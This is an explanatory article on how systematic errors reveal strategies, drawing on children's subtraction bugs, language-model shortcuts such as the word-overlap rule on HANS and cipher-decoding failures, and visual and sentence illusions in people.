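# What systematic failures reveal about how language models work

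## What can a wrong answer reveal about how a language model works?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces text of its own, such as answers, essays or computer code. Models that solve very hard problems still get some easy ones wrong, often in the same way each time. A systematic failure is an error that, unlike a random slip, recurs in a predictable form across repeated tries and similar items. Researchers use systematic failures as evidence about a model's strategy, which is the procedure it follows to get from inputs to answers on a kind of task, whether or not it could describe that procedure. The method is older than language models and is easiest to see in school arithmetic.

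### A child's subtraction errors

Suppose a child writes 52 − 17 = 45 and 81 − 28 = 67, when the correct answers are 35 and 53. Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which is on top, produces both mistakes. In the first problem, this gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4. Anyone who has noticed this rule can predict that the child will answer 63 − 48 with 25.

Correct answers would have been less useful. No column in 58 − 23 needs borrowing, so the child's rule and the proper method both give 35, and a teacher who sets only problems like this can't tell which one the child is using. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) cite an older form of this point from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, that a correct output shows that a system can produce the answer but reveals little about how.

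John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who published their main paper on the subject in 1978, borrowed the programmer's word "bug" for a faulty rule of this kind. According to Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* (1980), saying that a pupil has a bug means predicting which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. The bug must account for a whole test before anyone accepts it. Their catalogue, drawn from several thousand pupils' tests, includes the smaller-from-larger rule and dozens of others. They distinguish bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something unintended.

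A bug can easily be mistaken for random error or for a different problem. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. In fact, whenever a column added up to more than nine, he wrote down the carried 1 and dropped the units digit. On a word problem about a car journey, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but his rule gave him 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

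The method had a mixed record with children, though. The diagnostic programs could not diagnose about half of the pupils, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992). Pupils also switch from one bug to another. In a 1990 passage quoted on the reference page *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, VanLehn attributed this to pupils following a stable but incomplete procedure, getting stuck at the same point each time, and improvising a different way out. So an error may be systematic in where the pupil gets stuck but variable in what the pupil then writes.

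### How a language model produces an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Models divide text differently. For example, Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to 999, while Qwen3 has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9 (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. The model can learn any regularity that improves these predictions, including one that a teacher would consider a mistake.

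Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning) and reinforce responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. They also train many recent models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

These later stages can remove an error. Jobanputra and colleagues gave subtraction problems to eight openly available pretrained models. Most did well on a − b when the answer was positive but very poorly when it was negative, often giving the right number without its minus sign. OLMo-2-32B got 13.7% of the negative problems right, but 96.6% if we ignore the sign. After instruction tuning, the eight models scored between 88% and 100% on the same kind of problem. We can therefore learn something from the pretrained models'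 error about what prediction alone had taught them, but very little about the chatbots that people use.

Researchers can also look behind the answer at the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, given a question x, is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The logarithm of an answer's probability, called its log-probability, turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. If a model gives 0.6 to the first token of a two-token answer and 0.5 to the second, the answer has probability 0.3 and a natural log-probability of about −1.2. Because this measure is graded, it distinguishes a model whose odds favor the wrong answer by 51 to 49 from one whose odds favor it by 99 to 1. Counting only right and wrong answers would treat the two models the same.

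A model's wrong answers can come partly from a bias towards one answer rather than a lack of ability. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on MNLI, a standard set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with all the nouns deleted. Accuracy fell by 28.2 points, but the share of items on which the model gave its most common answer also rose from 38% to 65%. Correcting the scores for this bias reduced the fall to 20.9 points, so the bias accounted for about a quarter of the apparent loss of ability.

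Such cases expose the gap between what psychologists and linguists call competence and performance. Competence is the capacity to meet a task's standard under good conditions, and performance is what a system does under the conditions of a given test. A low score shows poor performance, but concluding that the system lacks competence takes further argument.

### What a failure can mean

The most obvious explanation for a wrong answer is that the model lacks the ability to get it right, and sometimes this is correct. For example, a program that receives the words of a sentence as an unordered collection cannot tell "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor", however the question is worded.

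Or the model may be following a different strategy from the one the test-maker had in mind, like the boy with his carried 1s. It may then have all or part of the ability, and the error shows what it does instead. A failure is most informative under this interpretation, and vision scientists have long relied on a similar one when they study illusions.

The test itself can be at fault. Something outside the ability being tested, such as the answer format or a limit on output length, may decide the result. The answer key may also decide it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama 3.1 model had been marked wrong on and found some room for interpretation in every one. On one item, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the same label as the model.

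The remaining explanation for a wrong answer is chance. The program that picks each token usually does so partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Researchers can account for this by repeating each question. Fascendini and colleagues, for example, put each of their items to each model ten times.

The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, by Song, Han and Goodman, sorts failures differently, into those intrinsic to the models' architecture, those confined to particular domains, and those that appear or disappear with minor changes of wording. These categories are useful for describing where models fail, but they don't establish what any single failure is evidence for. An answer that changes with the wording, for example, could reflect a crude strategy, a confusing question or luck.

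### The inference as a likelihood ratio

Statisticians have a standard way to say how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Let E be the observed answers, and let A and B be two explanations of them. The likelihood ratio is

P(E | A) / P(E | B),

the probability of those answers if A is true, divided by their probability if B is true. Multiplying the odds that one gave to A over B beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however striking the errors look.

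The child's sums make a small worked example, using invented probabilities. The pupil is assumed to carry out a procedure faithfully about nine times in ten, and any particular stray answer is assumed to have a probability of about 0.01.

| What the child does | 58 − 23 = 35 | 52 − 17 = 45 | 81 − 28 = 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Borrows, but forgets to reduce the tens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
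| Uses the correct method, with slips | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Guesses a two-digit number | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The correct answer in the first column rules out little except guessing. The answer 45 favors smaller-from-larger over the correct method by 0.9 to 0.01, or 90 to 1. But it doesn't favor either faulty rule over the other, because a child who borrows ten for the units column and forgets to take it from the tens also gets 45. Only 81 − 28 distinguishes the two rules, because forgetful borrowing would give 63. If a teacher initially thought forgetful borrowing was twice as common as smaller-from-larger, the odds on smaller-from-larger would stay at 1 to 2 through the second sum and rise to 45 to 1 after the third.

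An error pattern is informative only if rival strategies predict different errors. This is easy to forget. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers questioned a simulated pupil, and they recorded one team at play. The first example was 17 + 5 = 13. After trying a few similar sums, the team announced that the pupil added the carried digit to the units digit, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3, with the 1 from 17 in front. That rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, but the pupil answered 15. For 51 + 1707, it answered 21. Adding all the digits in both numbers fits every one of these answers. The early answers had not distinguished the two rules because the team had kept choosing problems on which both rules gave the same answer.

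Multiplying the ratios from separate items is valid only if the items are independent once the strategy is fixed, so ten near-copies of one question do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. The calculation also compares only the explanations that somebody has proposed. The ratio of 8,100 to 1 (90 × 90, from the table) favors the smaller-from-larger rule over the correct method, but it does not rule out a third rule that nobody considered.

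### A language case: the word-overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, applied this logic to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). Programs trained on the MNLI dataset were scoring well on it, but McCoy and colleagues suspected that they were answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise.

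They had a reason for the guess before they saw any errors. In MNLI's training examples, they counted 2,158 cases that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 contained a negation, which a program could learn to treat as an exception. Training for accuracy on such data would do little to push a program beyond relying on shared words.

The test needed sentences for which the overlap rule and real understanding give different answers. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and the rule yields the correct answer. Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge". The words are the same, so the rule still yields "entailment", which is now wrong. Two items that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right answer changes, form a matched pair.

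McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a set of 30,000 items, from templates. A third of the items tested plain overlap. The rest tested two narrower versions of the rule, one under which any unbroken run of words from the premise counts as entailed ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced") and one under which any complete clause or phrase does ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept"). For each version, "entailment" was the right answer for half the items. To keep the test fair, the researchers paired nouns and verbs so that every sentence was plausible, and used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data.

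Four programs took the test, including BERT, a Google language model that was then the state of the art. All four were almost always right when the overlap rule gives the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gives the wrong one. Guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%, so something in the sentences was consistently steering the programs to the wrong answer.

The other explanations fit the evidence poorly. If the items had been too hard or badly worded, people should have shown the same lopsided errors. But online workers got 76% right, with similar scores on both kinds of item (75% and 77%), and three linguists averaged 97%. It is harder to rule out that the programs lacked the necessary ability. McCoy and colleagues retrained them with 30,000 additional examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set, and most then did very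 well. The exception, a program with no access to word order, kept failing on constructions where order matters. Retraining shows that the others could learn the distinction, but not that they could make it beforehand. Separate work by Yoav Goldberg gave evidence that BERT already handled some grammar that depends on telling subjects from objects.

BERT did not always apply the overlap rule. It scored 0% when only the subject and object were swapped, but 39% on sentences with "and" (from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor") and 49% on clauses that followed "if" and similar words. "Relies on word overlap" therefore approximates its strategy well but not fully. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on additional examples that left out some constructions, it scored 0% on passive sentences whose right answer was "entailment". This was probably because all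 the passives in the new examples had the opposite answer, so BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another.

The basic result has held up for models of that type. In the baseline runs of *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard training scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the overlap items where the rule gives the wrong answer. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, although that answer is correct for only half of them.

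BERT and its contemporaries were superseded long ago, and their scores don't show how current systems perform. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight chat models on HANS items without giving them worked examples. GPT-4, which has itself been replaced several times since, scored 100% on the plain overlap items that BERT had failed. On the unbroken-run items, it scored 95.8% when the rule gives the right answer and 73.5% when it gives the wrong one, a much weaker form of the same pattern.

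One of the weaker models in that study shows why the likelihood ratio needs more than one test. With three worked examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B was right on every HANS item where the answer was "entailment" and wrong on every other item. Those results fit the overlap rule perfectly, but they would look the same if the model answered "entailment" to everything. On ordinary MNLI items, which have three possible labels in balanced numbers, the same model scored 35.6%, barely above chance. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, so it cannot have been answering "entailment" to everything.

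## How do illusions reveal mechanisms in human vision, and how far does the comparison carry?

BERT's overlap rule worked on most of its training examples and failed on a small, predictable set of other sentences. Many visual illusions, which are mismatches between a physical scene and what people see in it, arise similarly. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal horizontal lines are drawn one above the other across a pair of lines that converge like railroad tracks, and most people see the upper line as longer. According to Lumen Learning's *Perception and Illusions*, the visual system treats the converging lines as a sign of depth. It therefore makes the upper line look longer to correct for its apparent distance. This correction would be right on an actual railroad, where the more distant of two lines that cast equally long images on the retina really is longer.

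Vision needs corrections like this because many different scenes can produce the same image on the retina. Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physiologist, held that what people see is their best guess about the world, based on their senses and past experience. That guess can be wrong when the scene is unusual, and the mistake depends on which regularity the guess relied on. This makes illusions useful, and Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Illusion* counts them among neuroscientists' most important tools. However, Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that the word has no coherent definition and that most of the standard examples belong in other classes of perceptual effect. For inferring a mechanism, whether the error is predictable matters more than what it is called.

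### A preference for slow motion

Motion is one of the best-studied cases. Someone watching a long straight edge through a small hole can see only the part of its movement at right angles to the edge, because sliding the edge along its own length doesn't change the view. Cells early in the visual system have the same limitation because each responds to only a small patch of the image. The brain therefore has to combine many ambiguous measurements into one motion.

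In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002), Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson set out to explain some odd results of this process. When a thin rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally if it contrasts strongly with its background, but diagonally if the contrast is low. They see a fat rhombus move horizontally at either contrast. Earlier researchers had proposed several rules for combining the motions of the edges. One rule picks the only velocity that fits every edge, which is the true, horizontal one. Another averages these motions, which gives a diagonal for the thin rhombus. Neither rule fits all the observations. A theory in which the brain switches between rules would fit them, but if the brain can switch freely, the theory could fit almost any result.

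Weiss and colleagues replaced the rules with two assumptions: the eye's measurements are noisy, and slow movements are more common than fast ones. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(v | I) ∝ P(v) × P(I | v)

In words, the probability of a velocity v, given the image measurements I, is proportional to how common that velocity is (the prior) times how probable those measurements would be if v were the true velocity (the likelihood). Weiss and colleagues gave both terms the shape of a bell curve. The prior is centered on zero, with spread σₚ, and the noise has spread σ. They solved the equation for motion in two dimensions. For a pattern moving along a single line, and leaving aside the random error in any one measurement, their solution reduces to

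v* = v × S / (S + σ²/σₚ²)

Here v is the true velocity, v* is the estimate, and S is the sum of the squared differences in brightness across the image. S grows with the square of the contrast. Suppose σ²/σₚ² is 1 and S is 9 at high contrast. The estimate is 90% of the true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third reduces S to 1, and the estimate falls to 50%. The formula predicts that faint patterns will look slower than they are, and people do see them that way.

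The bias makes the estimates more accurate on average. In the low-contrast case above, the noise in a raw measurement is as large as the spread of true speeds. Halving every measurement therefore halves the average squared error, if slow motion is as common as the prior implies. The review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* also notes that a model with the slow prior does better on naturalistic scenes than one without it.

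The same formula explains the rhombus. Each edge is compatible with a line of possible velocities. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so their lines almost coincide. When noise blurs these lines at low contrast, a long stretch of velocities fits both edges about equally well. The slowest velocity in that stretch is diagonal, and the prior favors it. High contrast sharpens the lines and leaves only the point where they cross, which is the true velocity. For a fat rhombus, the lines cross at a wide angle, so only a small range of velocities fits both edges even when the lines are blurred.

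To test the account, Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat. The direction they reported shifted gradually, as the formula predicted. The formula has one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to σₚ, and making it ten times larger or smaller did not change the pattern. No setting could make thin rhombuses look more accurate than fat ones, or faint ones more accurate than bold ones. The theory could therefore have failed the test, unlike a theory that can switch rules at will. Weiss and colleagues' theory also reproduced the main trends in half a dozen sets of published results on other moving patterns.

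Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the slow prior or for their model of the noise. They also acknowledged that they adjusted the free parameter by hand for each experiment and that their basic model did not match exactly how apparent speed falls with contrast.

Later work has found harder problems for the slow prior. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, found that at low contrasts the slowing effect was weaker for fast patterns, which a simple slow prior does not predict. *But Still It Moves* tested a rival explanation, that the visual system has learned how speed and contrast go together in natural images. The experimenters made the moving patterns less reliable without changing their contrast. This should make motion look slower if people rely on a slow prior, but not if contrast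 itself is the cue. The results favored the contrast explanation. The slow prior may therefore be the wrong explanation for these errors, though it remains a good example of how to derive errors from a theory.

### The Hermann grid

The Hermann grid, an older illusion, shows how long a wrong explanation can last. The grid is a set of white lines crossing on a black background. People see faint grey spots at the crossings, except at the one they are looking at directly.

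In 1960 Baumgartner proposed what became the standard textbook explanation of the dark spots in the Hermann grid. Certain cells in the retina each respond to light in a small region called the receptive field. Light in the center of this region excites the cell, and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it. At a crossing, two white lines pass through the ring, but between crossings only one does. The cell at the crossing therefore receives more inhibition and responds less, so the spot looks darker. The theory also explains why the spot disappears when one looks straight at it. According to Illusions Index's *Hermann Grid*, cells at the center of the retina have receptive fields small enough to fit entirely inside the crossing.

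The proposed mechanism was real, its location was plausible, and it predicted the error. In a 1994 review, Lothar Spillmann still judged it the most plausible explanation of the Hermann grid illusion. Yet *Global Factors in the Hermann Grid Illusion* had already shown that the effect grows with the number of crossings when they form an orderly grid, but not when they are scattered. A purely local mechanism should not depend on the number of crossings or their arrangement.

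In 2004 János Geier and colleagues replaced the figure's straight lines with gentle sine curves that still crossed at right angles. The spots vanished, even when the height of the wave was less than a tenth of its length, and measurements on 29 people confirmed this. Bach's *Grid Illusions, curved, Hermann Grid* reprints their abstract and lets visitors bend the lines. The curves leave the balance of light between the center and the ring unchanged, so the spots should have stayed if Baumgartner's theory were right.

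Conversely, Schiller and Carvey (2005) found in *The Hermann grid illusion revisited* that the spots remained after some changes to the grid that should have altered the retinal cells' responses. The receptive fields are also not laid out as the theory assumes. Schiller and Carvey proposed that cells in the visual cortex produce the spots instead. The brain model in *Dynamic decorrelation as a unifying principle*, which suppresses redundant signals, also predicts spots on straight grids and none on wavy ones. The curved grid therefore refuted the retinal explanation but did not settle which of the others is right.

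Finer variants of an illusion give a new theory more to explain. Hamburger, Baier and Spillmann (2012), in *The Tilted Hermann Grid Illusion*, tilted the horizontal bars of the grid by increasing amounts. Observers saw only spots at first, then spots and dark bands, and finally only bands. A theory that predicts when the spots will disappear and what will replace them is stronger than one that predicts only that they will disappear.

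Variants of an illusion can also expose a bad measurement. Researchers often measured the strength of the Hermann illusion by placing a white disk over a crossing and dimming the disk until it disappeared. Howe and Livingstone (2007), in *The Use of the Cancellation Technique to Quantify the Hermann Grid Illusion*, distorted the grid enough to destroy the illusion. This did not lower the brightness at which the disk disappeared, so the technique had been measuring a different effect.

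### Do two systems fail on the same items?

The experiments on motion and grids each test a proposed mechanism. Researchers sometimes ask a broader question: whether two systems work in the same way at all. They can't tell from equal scores, because two pupils can both get 80% of their sums right and get entirely different sums wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing errors item by item, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

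Two accurate systems will agree on many items by chance, simply because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The term p₁p₂ is the chance that both are right, and the other term is the chance that both are wrong. If c_obs is the agreement actually observed, then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

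A κ of 0 means that the two systems agree as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. If both systems have 80% accuracy, the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. On 100 items, each system makes 20 errors, and κ depends on how many of those errors are on the same items.

| Errors in common | Both right | Only one right | Agreement | κ |
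|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks that classify images. The people and the networks named the object in ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the shape-and-texture pictures, the average κ was 0.33 between two people, 0.62 between two networks, and close to zero between a person and a network. Line drawings gave a similar result, with 0.32 between people and 0.48 between networks.

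More accurate networks did not generally make more human-like errors. On the shape-and-texture pictures, AlexNet, from 2012, had a κ of 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, which its designers modeled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, an ordinary network. On silhouettes, however, more accurate networks agreed more with people. These classifiers are old, and the numbers do not describe current systems.

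Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors, which kappa (κ) measures, a necessary but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies. Two sorting programs, for example, can follow different procedures and always produce the same list. Similar errors are necessary only if the errors are systematic, because two copies of one program that made only random slips would have a κ near zero. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer a system gives. If one system takes a cat for a dog and the other takes it for a chair, they count as agreeing. The subtraction bugs are a much stricter standard because they predict the digits of each wrong answer. Kappa is also undefined if both systems get everything right, so comparing strong models requires hard tests.

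### Sentences that mislead readers

For language models, the closest human counterpart is a sentence that misleads readers. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what the number of people is being compared with. One explanation, which has the same form as the account of slow motion, is that readers weigh how likely a writer is to intend a given meaning against how likely the writer is to garble that meaning into the sentence they read.

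Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, tested this explanation with graded variants. They collected ratings from 494 people, who found "than I have" more acceptable than versions such as "than the teacher has". They then estimated the two probabilities from language models and separate human data. The resulting scores tracked the ratings of the variants, even after controlling for each sentence's own probability.

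*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested whether the Russia sentence and two others also mislead BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which newer models have long since replaced. One of the others, which linguists call the depth-charge illusion, is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". It seems to mean that one should never ignore a head injury. Literally, it means that one can ignore every head injury, however trivial, just as "No dog is too small to be loved" means that one can love every dog, however small. The other is "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". The word "ever" needs a negation that applies to the main clause, but "no" is inside the description of the hunter. People reading quickly often miss the mistake.

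The researchers counted a model as misled if it gave the illusory sentence a higher probability than a plainly bad one. They made this comparison for the whole sentence and, separately, for a single critical word. No model behaved like people throughout. At the critical word, all four models were misled by the "ever" sentence, but only RoBERTa and GPT-3 were misled by the depth-charge sentence. Neither sentence misled any model when the whole sentence was measured.

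Variants were again more informative than the original sentences. Replacing "no" with "never" or "didn't" removes the "ever" illusion for people, but the models were still misled according to at least one of the two measures. This suggests that the models' error has a different cause, even though it looks like the human one. Resemblance to human errors can also be misleading with pictures. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, found that many vision-language models, which take images as well as text, report illusions in pictures that contain none.

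*What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions* (Paape, 2026) also compared model sizes, using Pythia, a set of models trained on the same text, and examined each model's 50 most likely continuations of each sentence. As model size increased, the "ever" illusion faded and then disappeared, while the depth-charge illusion generally became stronger. If a single weakness in handling negation caused both illusions, they should have changed in the same direction.

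The small models may succeed on depth-charge sentences without understanding them. To complete "No detail is too small to be …" correctly, a model needs a word like "noticed". A model that ignores "No" and completes only "too small to be …" will choose the same word. So a model can avoid an illusion by using a cruder strategy than the one that produces it.

Paape also argues that plain next-word predictors show both illusions even though they cannot reason about a speaker's slips, so such reasoning may not be needed to explain the illusions in people. Whether this follows depends on what counts as reasoning. Zhang, Wang and Shain treat their theory as a description of what readers compute and make no claim about how they do it. Training on text that contains many slips could teach a model to approximate the same calculation.

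Newer models handle some of these sentences far better than people do. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models simple questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. People got 28% of the depth-charge questions right, well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, although the study also counted slow answers as wrong. GPT-5, since superseded, got 83%.

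GPT-5 did much worse on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. For example, one question asked whether the man hunted the deer in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The expected answer is no, because the deer is the subject of "ran". When set to do little reasoning before answering, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on four types of garden-path sentence, while people averaged 25.8%.

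Another model in the study, o4-mini, ranked the seven kinds of sentence by difficulty almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.93. But this correlation compares only seven averages, so it doesn't show that o4-mini and people failed on the same sentences, which kappa would measure.

### Where the analogy holds

Knowing the truth does not dispel a visual illusion. Someone who has measured the Ponzo lines still sees them as unequal. Human language illusions vary in this respect. The depth-charge illusion often survives correction, but the "ever" illusion is easier to spot. Model errors vary too. When Amouyal and colleagues had GPT-5 reason more before answering, its average score on garden-path sentences rose by about 42 points, to around 88%. The smallest Qwen model they tested got worse on six of the seven kinds of sentence when they turned its reasoning on. An error that disappears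 with extra reasoning is more like a hasty first reading than the Ponzo illusion, though extra reasoning is not quite the same as being told the truth.

A model's internal activity may offer a closer parallel to the viewer who knows an image is an illusion but still sees it. *When Context Misleads* (2026) studied short Dutch stories that readers take to be coherent when they are not. Ten models showed signs of the same illusion. Yet linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, could pick up information about whether a story was coherent. A probe alone cannot show whether the model used that information to predict the next word.

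Visual illusions are also widely shared, so researchers can treat them as evidence about human vision in general, although the strength of the motion illusions varies substantially from person to person. Language models do not necessarily share their failures. Pythia models trained on the same text showed different illusions at different sizes, and scores on the depth-charge questions ranged from 33% for one Llama model to 83% for GPT-5. Image classifiers, however, resembled one another more than people resembled one another. A systematic failure in one language model is therefore evidence about that model, and researchers need further tests to learn whether others share it.

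Vision scientists can check their theories against what physiologists have learned separately about the eye and brain, as Schiller and Carvey did with the known layout of retinal cells. Researchers with access to a language model's internal numbers can record or change any of them, which no one can do with a living retina. Models are also easier to test. Amouyal and colleagues gave each person only one test sentence, to avoid fatigue and learning, and needed 5,380 responses. A model can answer thousands of variants, each in a fresh conversation.

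The slow-motion account applies only partly to language models. It depends on noisy measurements, whereas a language model receives its tokens exactly and is uncertain about what the writer meant or what comes next. But pretraining can give a model something like a prior. Weiss and colleagues had to assume how common slow movements are, while researchers who have a language model's training text can count how often a pattern occurs, as McCoy and colleagues did for the overlap rule.

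## Can a model's errors be predicted from the way it was trained?

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found a reason in BERT's training data to expect its errors on HANS. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues later extended this idea from one dataset to language models in general. They start with the problem a system is trained to solve, work out which strategies would help, then look for tasks on which those strategies give wrong answers. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and compare it to explaining back pain by noting that the mammalian skeleton evolved for walking on four legs.

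Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word, which is called autoregression. In "Embers of Autoregression," McCoy and colleagues predicted three "embers," or traces that this training leaves when people use a model for something else. Models should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text (output probability) and when the task is common in training text (task probability). They should sometimes also do better when the text in the question is likely (input probability). Surprisingly, these effects should appear even on tasks with one fixed answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant.

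### Decoding a message by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The best-known version online is rot-13 ("rotate by 13"), which people on puzzle forums use to hide hints. To decode it, a reader moves each letter back 13 places, wrapping around from A to Z where necessary. In the coded word "Jryy", J is the 10th letter, and 10 − 13 + 26 = 23, which is W. The other letters give e, l and l, so the word is "Well". In rot-12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx". I is the 9th letter, and 9 − 12 + 26 = 23, which is W again. Anyone who can decode the first word by this method can decode the second.

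GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, but when the same sentence was in rot-12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12 in C4, a large collection of web text used as a stand-in for GPT-4's unpublished training data.

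The argument about likely answers uses Bayes' rule, as the slow-motion account of human vision does:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When a model decodes a message written in a cipher, the likelihood P(input | output) is 1 for the one sentence that produces the coded message and 0 for every other sentence, so the prior P(output) should not affect the answer. But a model that learned from examples will not have estimated the likelihood perfectly. If it gives several sentences a likelihood above zero, the prior helps determine which one the model outputs.

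Suppose the hidden sentence is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of this sentence, and that the model gives "bjy" a likelihood of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". The odds on "own" are then 1,000 × 0.01 / 0.9, or about 11 to 1, so the model gets the word wrong. If the word is "own" and the likelihoods for "bja" are the reverse, the odds on the right answer are 1,000 × 0.9 / 0.01, or 90,000 to 1. More precise decoding would remove the error without any change in the prior. If the likelihood of "bjy" given "own" fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, the odds would be 9 to 1 on "owl".

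Errors are more likely on rare tasks because the model has seen few examples of them, so its estimates of how well each possible output fits the input are rougher. In the extreme case, every sentence fits the coded message equally well according to these estimates, and the model writes whichever sentence is most probable regardless of the message. The probability of the input should matter less often, because a model that has learned a general procedure can apply it to inputs it has never seen.

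The argument that McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) make in *Embers of Autoregression* concerns how a good solution to the prediction problem would look from outside. In a footnote to the paper's longer first version, they say they do not claim that language models actually compute a likelihood and a prior.

### Eleven tasks and five models

The 2024 paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all five. Most of the 11 tasks had 100 examples per condition. The likely sentences came from Global Voices, an online news service. To make less likely ones, the researchers swapped some words for improbable but grammatical alternatives of the same length, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of the altered sentences.

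GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct output was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of likely sentences from rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, but only 13% of shuffled ones. When the correct output was unlikely, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53% at reversing a list of words, and from 83% to 2% at swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. McCoy and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of output probability in all but two combinations of model and task in this comparison. Gemini got every cipher wrong, so its accuracy couldn't vary with probability, and Claude 3 formed common and rare acronyms about equally well.

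To study task probability, they paired common tasks with rare ones that are about as complex. These are GPT-4's results in the 2023 version:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
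| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

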